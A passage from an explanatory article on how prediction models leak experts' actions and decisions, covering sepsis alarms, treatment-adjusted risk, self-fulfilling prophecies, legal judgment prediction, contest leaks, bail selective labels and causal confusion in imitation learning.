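|---|---|---|
| qSOFA | 0.63 | 0.58–0.65 |
| Bland | 0.77 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Bland plus questions | 0.83 | 0.78–0.83 |
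| 24 inputs | 0.82 | Not tested |

A few simple questions seem to work as well as a much longer list of inputs, and the scores held up over two years and a change of record system. The scores are far below Delahanty and colleagues' 0.93, but the comparison is unfair to the triage models. In Prasad and colleagues' training group, 99% of patients with sepsis had a lactate test in the emergency department, compared with 49% of the others. A model whose only input was whether someone had ordered the test would have an AUROC of 0.75, close to the bland model's 0.78 on the same patients.

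The improvement from the questions needs more caution. The second question is directly about another clinician's suspicion, such as a referring doctor's. Using that suspicion at triage is legitimate because the information is already available, but it won't help a patient whom nobody has suspected. Chart reviewers also answered the questions from notes that included the emergency clinician's account of the illness, which may contain details that a triage nurse wouldn't have had. The sepsis criteria required cultures and antibiotics, so the study can't show how the models would perform on patients whose sepsis went unrecognised throughout.

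False alarms would also be more common than in the paper's main results. At the lower of two thresholds, the model with questions had an average sensitivity of 79%, a specificity of 67% (the share of patients without sepsis whom it correctly left unflagged) and a positive predictive value of 52% (the share of flagged patients who had sepsis) at the four hospitals. But the researchers had added patients who were likely to have sepsis. Among 750 randomly chosen patients in the earlier period, only 57 (7.6%) had it. At that rate, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of about 16%. The real figure could be somewhat higher, because many of the added patients without sepsis looked septic and were hard to classify.

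With that many false alarms, the score is better suited to prompting a simple check than to starting treatment. Prasad and colleagues suggest messages such as a reminder to consider a lactate test or repeat the vital signs within an hour. They also suggest running the bland model first and asking the extra questions only when its score is high, so that nurses see fewer pop-ups.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment

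Better inputs don't solve the asthma problem, in which treatment lowers the recorded risk. A doctor deciding whether to admit a pneumonia patient needs to know the risk if the patient goes home. Statisticians write this as

P(Y^home = 1 | X = x)

Y is 1 if the patient dies, and X is what the model knows about the patient. The potential outcome Y^home is what Y would be if the doctor sent the patient home, whatever the doctor actually does. The records instead show the death rate among patients whom doctors chose to send home.

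Suppose 1,000 pneumonia patients have the same age and vital signs, but 400 of them are breathless. Doctors admit 360 of the breathless patients and 150 of the other 600:

| | Patients | Sent home | Deaths at home | Death rate at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathless | 400 | 40 | 8 | 20% |
| Not breathless | 600 | 450 | 9 | 2% |
| All | 1,000 | 490 | 17 | 3.5% |

A model without breathlessness as an input would learn that 3.5% of such patients die at home. If doctors sent all 1,000 home, the figure would be 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 2% = 9.2%. In general, if L stands for the recorded reasons for treatment that X leaves out,

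P(Y^home = 1 | x) = Σ P(L = l | x) × P(Y = 1 | home, x, l)

Weighting gives the same answer. Each breathless patient who went home counts as ten (400/40), and each of the others who went home counts as 1.33 (600/450). The weighted number of deaths is 8 × 10 + 9 × 1.33 = 92 in 1,000.

Van Geloven and colleagues list three assumptions behind such calculations. The first, exchangeability, is that the records contain every reason for treatment that also affects the outcome. If nobody recorded who was breathless, the model would still predict 3.5%, and nothing in the data would show the mistake. The second, consistency, is that a patient's untreated risk is the same whether treatment is unavailable or just not given. It would fail if, for example, people took better care of themselves because they knew they couldn't have the treatment.

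The third assumption is positivity, which means that some patients of every relevant kind went untreated. Strict policies violate this assumption. If doctors admit all 400 breathless patients, the weight is 400/0 and no calculation can supply the death rate without admission. A rule that sends every asthmatic to intensive care has the same effect. A slightly looser rule still leaves few untreated patients to learn from. If 50 of 1,000 asthmatics get ordinary care and 10 of them die, each of the 50 stands for 20 patients, and one more death raises the estimate from 20% to 22%.

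A model can fill such gaps by extrapolating from similar patients, but its estimates then depend on its assumptions about asthma. It would be safer for the tool to give no estimate for these patients and leave the existing policy in place.

### Treatment that starts later

Many treatments start weeks or years after the prediction, and van Geloven and colleagues show how much this matters. They followed 2,045 Dutch patients who had started dialysis, 749 of whom later received a kidney transplant. For a 50-year-old on haemodialysis, they estimated four different ten-year risks:

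| Risk | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Death if nobody received a transplant | 59–62% |
| Death under the transplant practice of the time | 43% |
| Death before a transplant | 34% |
| Death or a transplant, whichever came first | 95% |

Each of these risks is a reasonable answer to some question. A bed planner would want the second kind, but only the first can inform a decision about whether to give a transplant, and only the first needs the three assumptions. The figures are illustrative, because the model's only predictors were age and type of dialysis. Published models are often unclear about which risk they give. Van Geloven and colleagues cite a review of 16 models of death on dialysis, five of which were published without any account of how transplants were handled.

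*Using marginal structural models to adjust for treatment drop‐in* (Sperrin, Martin and colleagues, 2018) applies the same idea to statins, which lower cholesterol. Developers often fit heart-risk models to people who aren't taking statins at the start. Some of those people start taking them soon afterwards, which the paper calls treatment drop-in. The statins lower their risk, so the model underestimates the risk similar patients would face without treatment.

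Their method, a marginal structural model, extends the weighting in the pneumonia example to repeated decisions. For each year, it estimates a person's chance of starting treatment from their latest risk factors and uses these chances to weight the data. It then fits a risk model with treatment as an input and predicts risk with treatment set to "none".

The correction can be large. In one simulation, half the patients were on treatment at each of two times, and the rule was to treat anyone whose untreated risk exceeded 40%. The weighted model selected 29.2% of patients. A model fitted to people untreated at the start selected 14.9%, and a model that ignored treatment selected 2.9%.

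In the records of 2,974,812 patients in England, the difference was smaller. The weighted model put 26.2% of people above a ten-year risk of 10%, compared with 22.6% for the usual approach, which is still about 107,000 more people. But the weighted model estimated that statins lower the odds of a cardiovascular event by only about 10%, and randomised trials have generally found larger benefits. Doctors may have prescribed statins to people at higher risk for reasons that weren't in the records. If so, even the corrected risks are probably too low.

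A newer approach takes the treatment effect from trials instead. Sperrin, Diaz-Ordaz and Pajouheshnia (2021), in *Treatment Drop-in*, call it pragmatic and promising. Suppose a model gives a patient a recorded risk of 9.5%, 40% of similar patients started statins early in the follow-up, and trials show that statins cut the risk by a quarter. The untreated risk is then 9.5% / (1 − 0.4 × 0.25) = 10.6%. That is above the 10% threshold for considering statins in England's guidelines, according to *A scoping review of causal methods enabling predictions under hypothetical interventions*. Unrecorded reasons for starting treatment don't bias the tr
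ials' estimate of the effect, but the calculation assumes that the effect is the same in ordinary practice and that patients who started statins had the same underlying risk as those who didn't.

*Making predictions under interventions*, a comparison of several methods in New Zealand primary care, found that including the treatment in an ordinary model often gave results similar to those of the causal methods. That is encouraging for heart disease, where doctors base prescriptions largely on recorded risk factors, but less so for a hospital ward, where a doctor may act on something unrecorded, such as the colour of a patient's skin. Most developers do not yet use either approach. Van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2025) note in *The Risks of Risk Assessment* that most prediction models are still developed from data that include patients who had already received the treatment.

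### Flagging patients who haven't had an expected treatment

A model of what clinicians do can also help find patients they have missed. Suppose 90 of 100 past patients with certain measurements received antibiotics within a few hours. If a new patient has the same measurements but has not received antibiotics, the hospital can ask someone to check, because this patient's care differs from the usual practice.

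A model can flag patients no one has yet worried about only if its inputs exclude signs of the current doctor's suspicion, such as culture orders. If culture orders were included, the model would learn that patients without one rarely get antibiotics. It would then predict no antibiotics for an overlooked patient and raise no alert.

A model trained on past orders also learns past mistakes. In *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards*, Pulick, Carey and colleagues (2026) therefore trained their models on doctors' judgements. Doctors at four US health systems read the charts of 3,995 ward patients who had scored high on an existing early-warning score. They judged that 2,480 of these patients were deteriorating, and recorded which treatments would prove lifesaving and would have been appropriate when the score rose. The models predicted the need for each of the ten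 most common treatments from about 50 kinds of measurement. The researchers left treatments out of the inputs, partly so that current practice wouldn't influence the predictions.

The AUROC was mostly between 0.7 and 0.9 at the health system held out for testing. Averaged across models, it was 0.87 for drugs that correct the heart's rhythm and 0.66 for blood thinners. A sizeable share of patients hadn't yet received the treatment when the score rose, so an alert could in principle have saved time.

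Reviewers' labels are better than raw orders, but they aren't fully independent of what the treating doctors did. The reviewers read notes from after the score rose, and nearly all the patients did eventually receive the treatment that the reviewers chose. Some of the models also used data on which measurements were missing, which showed who had been tested. The study excluded the 1,515 false alarms from training and testing. A hospital can't do that when an alarm goes off, so the models would also recommend treatments for patients who aren't deteriorating. The study didn't test whether the recommendations speed up care.

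### How a score changes the care it predicts

Once staff can see a score, it can influence the decisions it was meant to anticipate. Prasad and colleagues describe an "awareness deadlock" in which the doctor doesn't suspect sepsis and orders no tests, the model gives a low risk because tests are missing, and the low score reassures the doctor. For example, the 71-year-old woman's initial score of 4% could have led the doctor on call to walk past her bed.

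The same thing can happen across a whole hospital. In the invented hospital, doctors ordered cultures for 90% of the patients who worried them. If they start to wait for a high score and that figure falls to 60%, the number of septic patients with a culture drops from 730 to 490, and the AUROC of a model that relies on the order falls from 0.80 to 0.69. The doctors' judgement is as good as before, but less of it is recorded. Prasad and colleagues argue that the risk is real but don't measure how often it occurs. A hospital could reduce the risk by displaying "not enough data" instead of a low score when key tests are missing.

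Successful treatment causes a different problem by making high scores look wrong. If an alarm flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would have deteriorated without prompt treatment, and treatment prevents half of those cases, the positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%. The alarm has helped 20 people, but a hospital that monitors only accuracy might switch it off.

Withholding treatment can do the opposite. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, the centre decides to reserve it for those with the best predicted survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But in this example, only fast-growing tumours respond to radiotherapy.

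With 100 patients of each kind and some invented survival rates, the results look like this:

| Policy | Slow-growing, alive at six months | Fast-growing, alive at six months | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiotherapy for everyone | 60 | 40 | 0.60 |
| Radiotherapy only for slow-growing tumours | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |

Under the new policy, 20 more patients die within six months, and the model's AUROC rises. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that the AUROC can't fall if a hospital used to treat everyone, the treatment harms nobody, and the hospital then uses the model to withdraw it from the patients with the worst outlook. In their simulations, harmful policies of this kind arose with ordinary treatment effects and sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1.

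Checking calibration, the agreement between predicted and actual risks, would show that something had changed, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. But the successful alarm is miscalibrated too, since it predicted 40 cases and 20 occurred. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment has made no difference to patients' outcomes.

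The proofs by van Amsterdam and colleagues cover a deliberately simple case, with one yes-or-no input and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one. The calibration result applies only to models that are meant to change treatment, so a bed-planning tool can stay well calibrated and be very useful. But even this simple case shows that good accuracy after launch isn't evidence of safety. To interpret a change in accuracy, a hospital must know which patients' treatment changed and whether that treatment works for them. Van Amsterdam and colleagues point out that US and European regulators' guidance on monitoring such software concentrates on predictive performance.

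### Silent trials and randomised trials

A silent trial, such as Dutta and colleagues' study of the second Epic model, avoids these feedback problems because staff don't see the scores. It also uses only what the record contains at each moment, so researchers don't have to reconstruct that later.

If an alarm is meant to find overlooked patients, the hospital could ask nurses and doctors to record which patients worry them during the silent period. Suppose 200 patients who had worried nobody develop sepsis, and the alarm flags 60 of them, along with 600 patients who worried nobody and stayed well. Staff would have to examine 11 of these flagged patients for each overlooked case they found. That figure is more useful than the alarm's overall AUROC for deciding whether to buy it.

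A silent trial can't show how staff will respond to the scores. To test this, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster-randomised trial, in which groups of clinicians are randomly assigned to see the model's output or not, as wards were in the CONCERN trial. Randomising individual patients would be less reliable, because a doctor who sees scores for some patients may start to treat the others differently. The trial compares patients' outcomes between the groups, so it doesn't matter whether the model's accuracy rises or falls. In the radiotherapy example, it would detect the 20 additional deaths. Comparing outcomes before and after launch might detect them too, but other changes in care over the same period could hide or exaggerate the effect.

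Trials of this kind are slow and expensive, and a hospital may have updated its model by the time the results arrive. As a compromise, the hospital could keep the scores hidden on a few randomly chosen wards after launch, for as long as it is unclear whether the model helps. Those wards would provide a continuing comparison of outcomes and new training records that the model's advice hasn't altered.

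## The same problem in law, data-mining contests and learning from demonstrations

Models outside medicine also learn from records that experts made. Judges write judgments, companies log how they handled each customer, and a driver's braking and steering can train a self-driving car. These records all contain expert-initiated data, which are entries that exist because an expert chose to act. In a hospital, the expert usually acts between the first signs of trouble and the outcome. Elsewhere, the expert's action may come after the outcome, determine whether anyone observes the outcome, or be what the model has to produce.

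### Judgments written after the decision

Legal judgment prediction means forecasting how a court will decide a case. A forecast could help an employee decide whether to bring a claim, but only if the model uses information that exists before the hearing. Researchers can rarely get claim forms and other early documents, so most train their models on published judgments. A judge writes the judgment after deciding the case and tends to select facts that support the decision, so a model can often infer the result from the facts in the judgment.

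*Shortcut Learning in Legal Judgment Prediction* (Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues, 2026) cites Medvedeva and McBride's 2023 argument that relatively few studies in this field predict future judgments. The rest mostly classify decisions that a court has already explained. This is temporal leakage in the strict sense, because a judge's account of the facts doesn't exist when the employee needs the forecast. In the sepsis case, the blood culture order was already in the 71-year-old woman's record when the model ran.

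To measure the effect, Watson and colleagues used 33,158 claims from 13,253 judgments of the UK Employment Tribunal, which hears disputes such as unfair dismissal. Claimants won 39.5% of the claims and lost 48.8%, and the rest had some other result. The models received a few words describing the claim and a case summary of about 80 words. A language model had written both from the finished judgment and had been told to leave the outcome out of the summary. Even so, human experts found language that gave away the outcome in 289 of the 1,128 test claims (26%), and all but one of the standard classifiers did better on those claims than on the others.

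The researchers then had a language model search the 5,000 three-word phrases that their best readable model used for any that might reveal the decision, such as "claimant failed to". It flagged 200. They measured accuracy by macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three possible results, here on a scale of 0 to 100. F1 combines positive predictive value and sensitivity in one number.

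| Who or what made the prediction | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Model with all 5,000 phrases | 62.3 |
| Same model, with the 200 phrases hidden during the test | 60.9 |
| Model retrained without the 200 phrases | 61.6 |
| Model with only the 200 phrases | 56.1 |
| Law PhD students with the same summaries | About 51 |

The 200 phrases alone give most of the accuracy, yet removing them before training lowers accuracy by less than one point, which could be chance in a test of this size. Clinicians' actions and routine measurements can also carry overlapping information, so neither the accuracy from the actions alone nor the drop from removing them is the share of accuracy that comes from leakage.

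The list of phrases is also rough. A law professor and a PhD candidate checked a sample of 30 and agreed on 73%. The language model agreed with the candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%. One flagged phrase that pointed towards a win was "unauthorised deduction from", which is probably the start of the name of a claim for unpaid wages. A claimant can state that name before the hearing, so part of the 56.1 may come from legitimate information about which claims tend to succeed. Some of the other 4,800 phrases probably still reveal the result.

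Watson and colleagues conclude that published judgments are usable if researchers check them for such cues. That seems a little generous, because the retrained model's 61.6 isn't a forecasting score either. Its summaries still come from finished judgments, so they contain the facts the judge thought important. A claimant doesn't know beforehand which facts those will be.

A more direct test is to train the models on documents written before the judgment. Watson and colleagues report that Medvedeva and colleagues did this in 2021 for the European Court of Human Rights, and that performance fell. But those documents may also lack facts that the court later relied on, so the fall doesn't measure leakage alone. Kamran and colleagues' test of the Epic sepsis model had the same problem.

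Large language models can also leak the outcome because their original training data may include the published judgment or commentary on it. Hiding phrases in the input doesn't prevent this. A safer test would use only cases that the court decided after the model's training data ends.

Law also differs from medicine in that the expert's decision is itself the outcome, since a claim succeeds when the tribunal says it does. A doctor's opinion doesn't determine whether a patient has a bloodstream infection, so a sepsis model that has only learned doctors' habits may miss the patients whom doctors overlook. A claimant wants to know what the tribunal will do, and a model of the tribunal's habits is what they need. The main fault in these studies is that the models' inputs reflect the judge's hindsight, which correct timestamps would fix.

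Even with perfectly timed documents, a model would learn from cases that lawyers' expectations had helped select. A lawyer who expects to lose may advise a client to settle or withdraw, so the cases that reach a judgment are probably more evenly matched than the average dispute.

### Erased diagnoses and telltale ID numbers

In a data-mining contest, the organisers publish a dataset and hold back some of the answers, and the team that predicts them best wins. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009) describe in *Medical Data Mining* how they won two medical contests in 2008, partly by finding answers that the organisers had accidentally left in the data.

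One contest asked teams to identify hospital records with a diagnosis code for pneumonia caught in hospital. The code could appear in three of the four tables, so the organisers had to delete it from all three. The deletions left gaps, and a missing code together with another feature marked many records as certain cases and others as certain non-cases. Rosset and colleagues estimate that this trace alone had an AUROC of 0.84, slightly above the 0.83 of the runner-up's complete entry.

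Their winning entry used the trace as an input and scored 0.88, but they also reached 0.88 without the trace. Their software built inputs automatically from the related tables, and they concluded that it had probably captured the trace by itself. A team could therefore benefit from such a leak without noticing it. The −1 in the lactate column was a trace of the same kind.

The other contest was about breast cancer, and the leak was in the patients' ID numbers:

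| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

By these counts, a model that ranked patients by ID range and ignored the mammograms would have an AUROC of about 0.95. The pattern also held in the contest's test data, so an ordinary held-out test would have confirmed it.

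Rosset and colleagues think this probably happened because the organisers combined data from several sources without fully hiding each patient's source. If one source was a clinic to which doctors refer women with suspicious lumps, the ID would partly reflect a doctor's suspicion. But the organisers could have produced the same pattern by adding cancer cases from a separate archive, which would involve no foresight. Contest leaks are therefore a poor guide to how much models rely on experts.

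Businesses have the same problem when they test a model on historical data before buying it. Rosset and colleagues write that leakage spoils many such trials and often leads to unrealistic expectations. In an invented example, a phone company wants to predict which customers will leave, using records that show who received a special discount. Staff offer the discount when a customer sounds ready to cancel, so it reveals their forecast, like the blood culture order. It also persuades some customers to stay, so it changes the outcome, like intensive care for patients with asthma.

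Kaufman, Rosset and Perlich propose a general rule for avoiding leakage, which they call a learn-predict separation, that keeps the data a model may learn from apart from what it has to predict. A developer can apply it by deciding what the model should predict and when, marking each entry as legitimate or not, and building the inputs only from legitimate entries. The rule depends on good data management from the start. In the pneumonia contest nobody had recorded precise times, so Rosset and colleagues couldn't always tell whether an entry came before the infection or resulted from it.

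The rule depends on the word "legitimate", which is also central to the definition of leakage in a later version of the work, *Leakage in data mining* (2012). The rule can keep the woman's blood culture order out of a sepsis alarm only if the developer has first decided that the order isn't legitimate for that purpose.

### Bail decisions that hide the outcome

When police arrest someone in the United States, a judge often has to decide whether they wait for trial at home or in jail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) points out that this decision depends on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. That makes it a natural task for a prediction model. But the records include whether a defendant returned to court only for those whom judges released. *The Selective Labels Problem* named this situation, in which the experts' own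 decisions determine which cases have a label.

Suppose 100 defendants have identical records. The judge sees that 50 of them have family in the courtroom and releases those 50, of whom 5 (10%) miss their court date. The judge jails the other 50, of whom 25 would have missed theirs. Nobody recorded who had family present, so a model learns that defendants with this record carry a 10% risk. If the court then releases all 100, 30% will miss their court date.

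The judge's decision isn't an input to this model, which is the main difference from the blood culture order. A developer can delete the order from the inputs, but no change to the inputs can recover the outcome that is lost when a judge jails someone. A defendant in jail can't fail to turn up, so the record doesn't show whether they would have if released.

Kleinberg and colleagues get around part of the problem by using the fact that some judges are stricter than others. If a court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, each judge sees a similar mix of defendants, including similar numbers with family in the courtroom. The method then works like this:

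1. Take the defendants whom a lenient judge released. Their outcomes are all known.
2. Rank them by the model's predicted risk.
3. Pretend to jail those at the top until the release rate matches a stricter judge's.
4. Compare how many of the remaining defendants missed court with the stricter judge's figure.

With 1,000 invented defendants for each judge, the results might be:

| | Released | Missed court |
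|---|---|---|
| Lenient judge | 900 | 180 |
| Strict judge | 800 | 144 |
| Lenient judge, then the model jails 100 more | 800 | 120 |

The strict judge jailed 100 more people than the lenient one and prevented 36 missed court dates. Jailing 100 more people chosen by the model would have prevented 60. The model chose only from defendants who had been released, so nobody had to guess what a jailed defendant would have done.

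The method is limited for the same reason. It tests a lenient judge and a model together, and can't show how the model would do with defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed. A judge may also care about more than missed court dates, such as violent crime. If the strict judge jailed people to prevent violence, comparing only court attendance is unfair to that judge.

Some hospitals could use the same method. The Pittsburgh pneumonia project had no outcomes for patients whom doctors had sent home. If patients see whichever doctor is on duty, and some doctors admit far fewer patients than others, researchers could follow up the patients whom the least cautious doctors sent home and test whether a model identifies those who should have been admitted.

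Where experts' decisions don't vary enough, researchers have to add assumptions. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* proposes filling in some of the missing outcomes where experts consistently make the same decision. This is reasonable if experts agree because they are right, but they might also agree because they share a prejudice. The approach resembles the suggestion that the pneumonia researchers could have recorded every patient with asthma as having died.

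Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, treat the missing outcomes as an identification problem, which means that more records of the same kind can't solve it. A researcher can still narrow the range of possible risks by making an assumption, as with the lactate levels of untested patients. In the example with 100 defendants, suppose the jailed defendants would have been one to five times as likely to miss court as those released. Their risk would then be between 10% and 50%, and the whole group's between 10% and 30%.

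*Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) describes new methods by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating systems under selective labels, which they tested on a real criminal justice case. D'Amour points out that the data for such evaluations come from the same decision system that the new one is supposed to improve.

### Driving policies that copy the last action

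In the cases so far, a person decides what to do about a model's prediction, but in imitation learning the model replaces the expert. The simplest version is behavioural cloning, in which a program learns from recorded demonstrations to predict the expert's action in each situation and then carries out that action. The resulting rule for choosing actions is called a policy.

de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate what can go wrong with a car that has a brake indicator on the dashboard. The light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. If the camera can see the dashboard, the policy can predict braking very accurately from the light, and learns to brake when the light is on. When it drives by itself, nobody has pressed the brake, so the light stays off and the car doesn't stop for a pedestrian. A policy that can't see the dashboard has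 to learn from the pedestrian, and drives better.

The light is a shortcut much like the chest tube in an X-ray, because both result from the expert's action. The driving case is more extreme because the policy has replaced the only person who would have turned on the light, while a hospital still has doctors who put in chest tubes.

Hiding the dashboard wouldn't be enough if the policy could still see the recent past. Suppose a driver brakes once in every 100 frames of video and holds the brake for 10 frames. The driver's action changes only twice, when braking starts and when it stops, so a policy that always repeats the previous action is right in 98 frames out of 100. If that policy controls a car that starts with the brake off, it will never brake.

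Real driving policies show something similar. de Haan and colleagues cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic driving game, which compared policies with and without information on the car's past positions:

| | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on held-out demonstrations | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

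The policy with more information predicted the expert better but drove worse. The number of collisions varied a lot between runs, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but the other driving measures were also worse.

de Haan and colleagues also produced the effect deliberately. They took simple video games and printed a symbol for the player's previous action on the screen. In Pong, the policy that could see the symbol predicted held-out demonstrations better than one that couldn't, but it scored fewer points when it played. Across their tests, policies with this extra information either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or never caught up.

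A held-out test doesn't reveal the fault because the expert was also in control during the held-out demonstrations. Similarly, a sepsis model that depends on clinicians' orders passes its held-out test because clinicians also placed the orders in the test data.

To find out which inputs caused the expert's actions, de Haan and colleagues trained one network that could work with any combination of inputs switched off. They then chose a combination either by asking an expert what to do in the situations where the combinations led to the most disagreement, or by letting the network act with different combinations and keeping the one that led to the best results. A hospital could ask doctors about disputed cases, but it couldn't compare models by letting them treat patients.

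If a developer already knows which input is misleading, neither step may be necessary. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) assumes that the misleading input is the expert's previous action, so its method can learn from recorded demonstrations alone. X-ray researchers were in a similar position once they knew about the tubes. Most hospital models have hundreds of inputs that might reflect a doctor's concern, and nobody has narrowed these down to the few that mislead.

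### When a model treats its own choice as an expert's

A policy can fail even if it ignores every shortcut in the image, because the expert may have known something that isn't in the record. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) starts with a game with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert has been told which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and the results, but the records don't show what the expert was told.

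The model predicts the expert's play correctly. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, and once the expert has opened one, it predicts a prize with certainty. If the model has to play, it picks a box at random, since the expert chose each equally often in the records. But if it then treats its own pick as it treated the expert's, it again predicts a prize with certainty. The correct probability is one half, because a random pick gives no information about where the prize is. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

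The second example shows how the mistake grows. A gambler faces five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which is best and chooses it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model isn't given this information, so it starts by assigning each machine a 20% probability of being the best.

Suppose the model plays machine 3 and wins nothing. To update the probability that machine 3 is the best, it should use only the result. A loss has a probability of 25% if machine 3 is the best and 75% if it isn't, so the new probability is

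(0.2 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75) = 7.7%

If the model also counts its own choice as evidence, it includes the chance that an expert would have chosen machine 3, which is 60% if the machine is the best and 10% if it isn't:

(0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25) / (0.2 × 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.75) = 33.3%

The model has lost and now rates the machine more highly than before. Each choice multiplies the odds by six, and each loss only divides them by three, so the odds double every time the model plays machine 3 and loses:

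| Losses in a row on machine 3 | Probability that it is the best, own choices as evidence | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 50% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 67% | 0.9% |

Ortega and colleagues ran each version three times for 20 rounds. When the model counted its own choices as evidence, it ended up playing mostly a wrong machine in two of the three runs. When it didn't, it tried more machines early on and was mostly playing the best one by the end of every run.

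The same error could occur in the invented hospital with 10,000 patients. Suppose the hospital lets the software order blood cultures, and the software orders one for a patient chosen at random. The patient's score rises from 3.4% to 37.5%, although nobody has learned anything new about the patient.

The correction is to treat the model's own actions as interventions, the term in causal inference for variables set from outside the system. The model may learn from the results of its action, but not from the fact that it took the action. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its own actions, normally does this.

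A model that learns by imitation needs a different kind of training. Ortega and colleagues have the model choose an action and continue from there, while an expert who knows the hidden facts says at each step what they would have done. The model's score depends on the probability it gave the expert's answer, so it learns what to do after its own uninformed choices, which the expert's records never contain.

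Recorded demonstrations alone don't allow this. If the expert in the record chose machine 1 and the model chooses machine 3, the record doesn't show what would have happened next. Another record that begins with machine 3 doesn't help, because the best machine may have been a different one that day. Ortega and colleagues show that even a dataset with every possible sequence would have this problem, which they described as unsolved in 2021. The researcher has to add assumptions about what the expert might have known, much as Shahin and colleagues concluded for hospital records.

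The same problem arises when a language model continues a conversation, because its own earlier text becomes part of the input for predicting the next word. Nearly all the text it was trained on came from people who had reasons for writing it. Ortega and colleagues describe a hypothetical fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, then treats its own sentence as information about the menu and repeats the claim after a customer has corrected it.

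A program that learns to repair computer systems from engineers' logs could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose the logs show engineers going straight to the faulty server but omit the phone calls in which a colleague told them which one it was. A program that imitates the engineers may pick a server without checking and then act as though the fault must be there. It would do better with logs that include the calls, or with demonstrations by engineers who had to find the fault themselves.

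The danger is smaller when the record contains nearly everything the expert used. If the model can read a label on the box that shows where the prize is, its choice is as well informed as the expert's and the delusion disappears. For this reason, Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical tasks.

### Which records have the same problem

Whether the medical lesson applies to another kind of record depends on three facts about the expert:

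| Record | Will the expert still act before the model does? | Did the expert know things the record lacks? | Did the action change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood culture order | Not for patients nobody has examined | Often | Not by itself |
| Published judgment | No, the claimant wants a forecast before the hearing | Yes, everything said at the hearing | The decision is the outcome |
| Bail decision | No, the judge wants the score first | Often, from seeing the defendant | Yes, jail prevents a missed court date |
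| Driver's braking | No, the policy replaces the driver | Sometimes | Yes, it prevents collisions |
| Discount from the phone company | Yes, if staff keep making offers | Often, from talking to the customer | Yes, some customers stay |

A model can use an expert's action as an input if the expert will still act before the model makes its prediction. The phone company can include discounts in a forecast of next month's income, and a hospital can include surgeons' discharge plans in a forecast of free beds. But the phone company can't include discounts in a model that tells staff whom to call, because the discount comes after the call. If a policy replaces the expert, the expert's actions are useful as examples of what to do, but not as inputs.

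The expert's knowledge matters most when a developer removes the expert's action or hands it over to a model. If a driver reacts only to what the camera also records, a policy can in principle learn to react to the same things. A bail judge who has watched the defendant in court, however, may have reasons that are missing from the inputs. Deleting the judge's decision then loses information, and copying it produces a policy that acts without those reasons. The swapping test by Alur and colleagues could help detect such reasons, but for bail it would need outcomes for the people who stayed in jail.

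In any field, an action that prevented harm can make a dangerous situation look safe. Drivers usually brake when a child runs into the road, so a collision seldom follows. A model trained on their journeys to predict collisions from the view ahead could rate a child in the road as a minor risk, just as the pneumonia models rated asthma. Removing the brake light from its inputs wouldn't fix this. The model would need to predict what happens if the driver doesn't brake, and good drivers' records contain very few examples of that.
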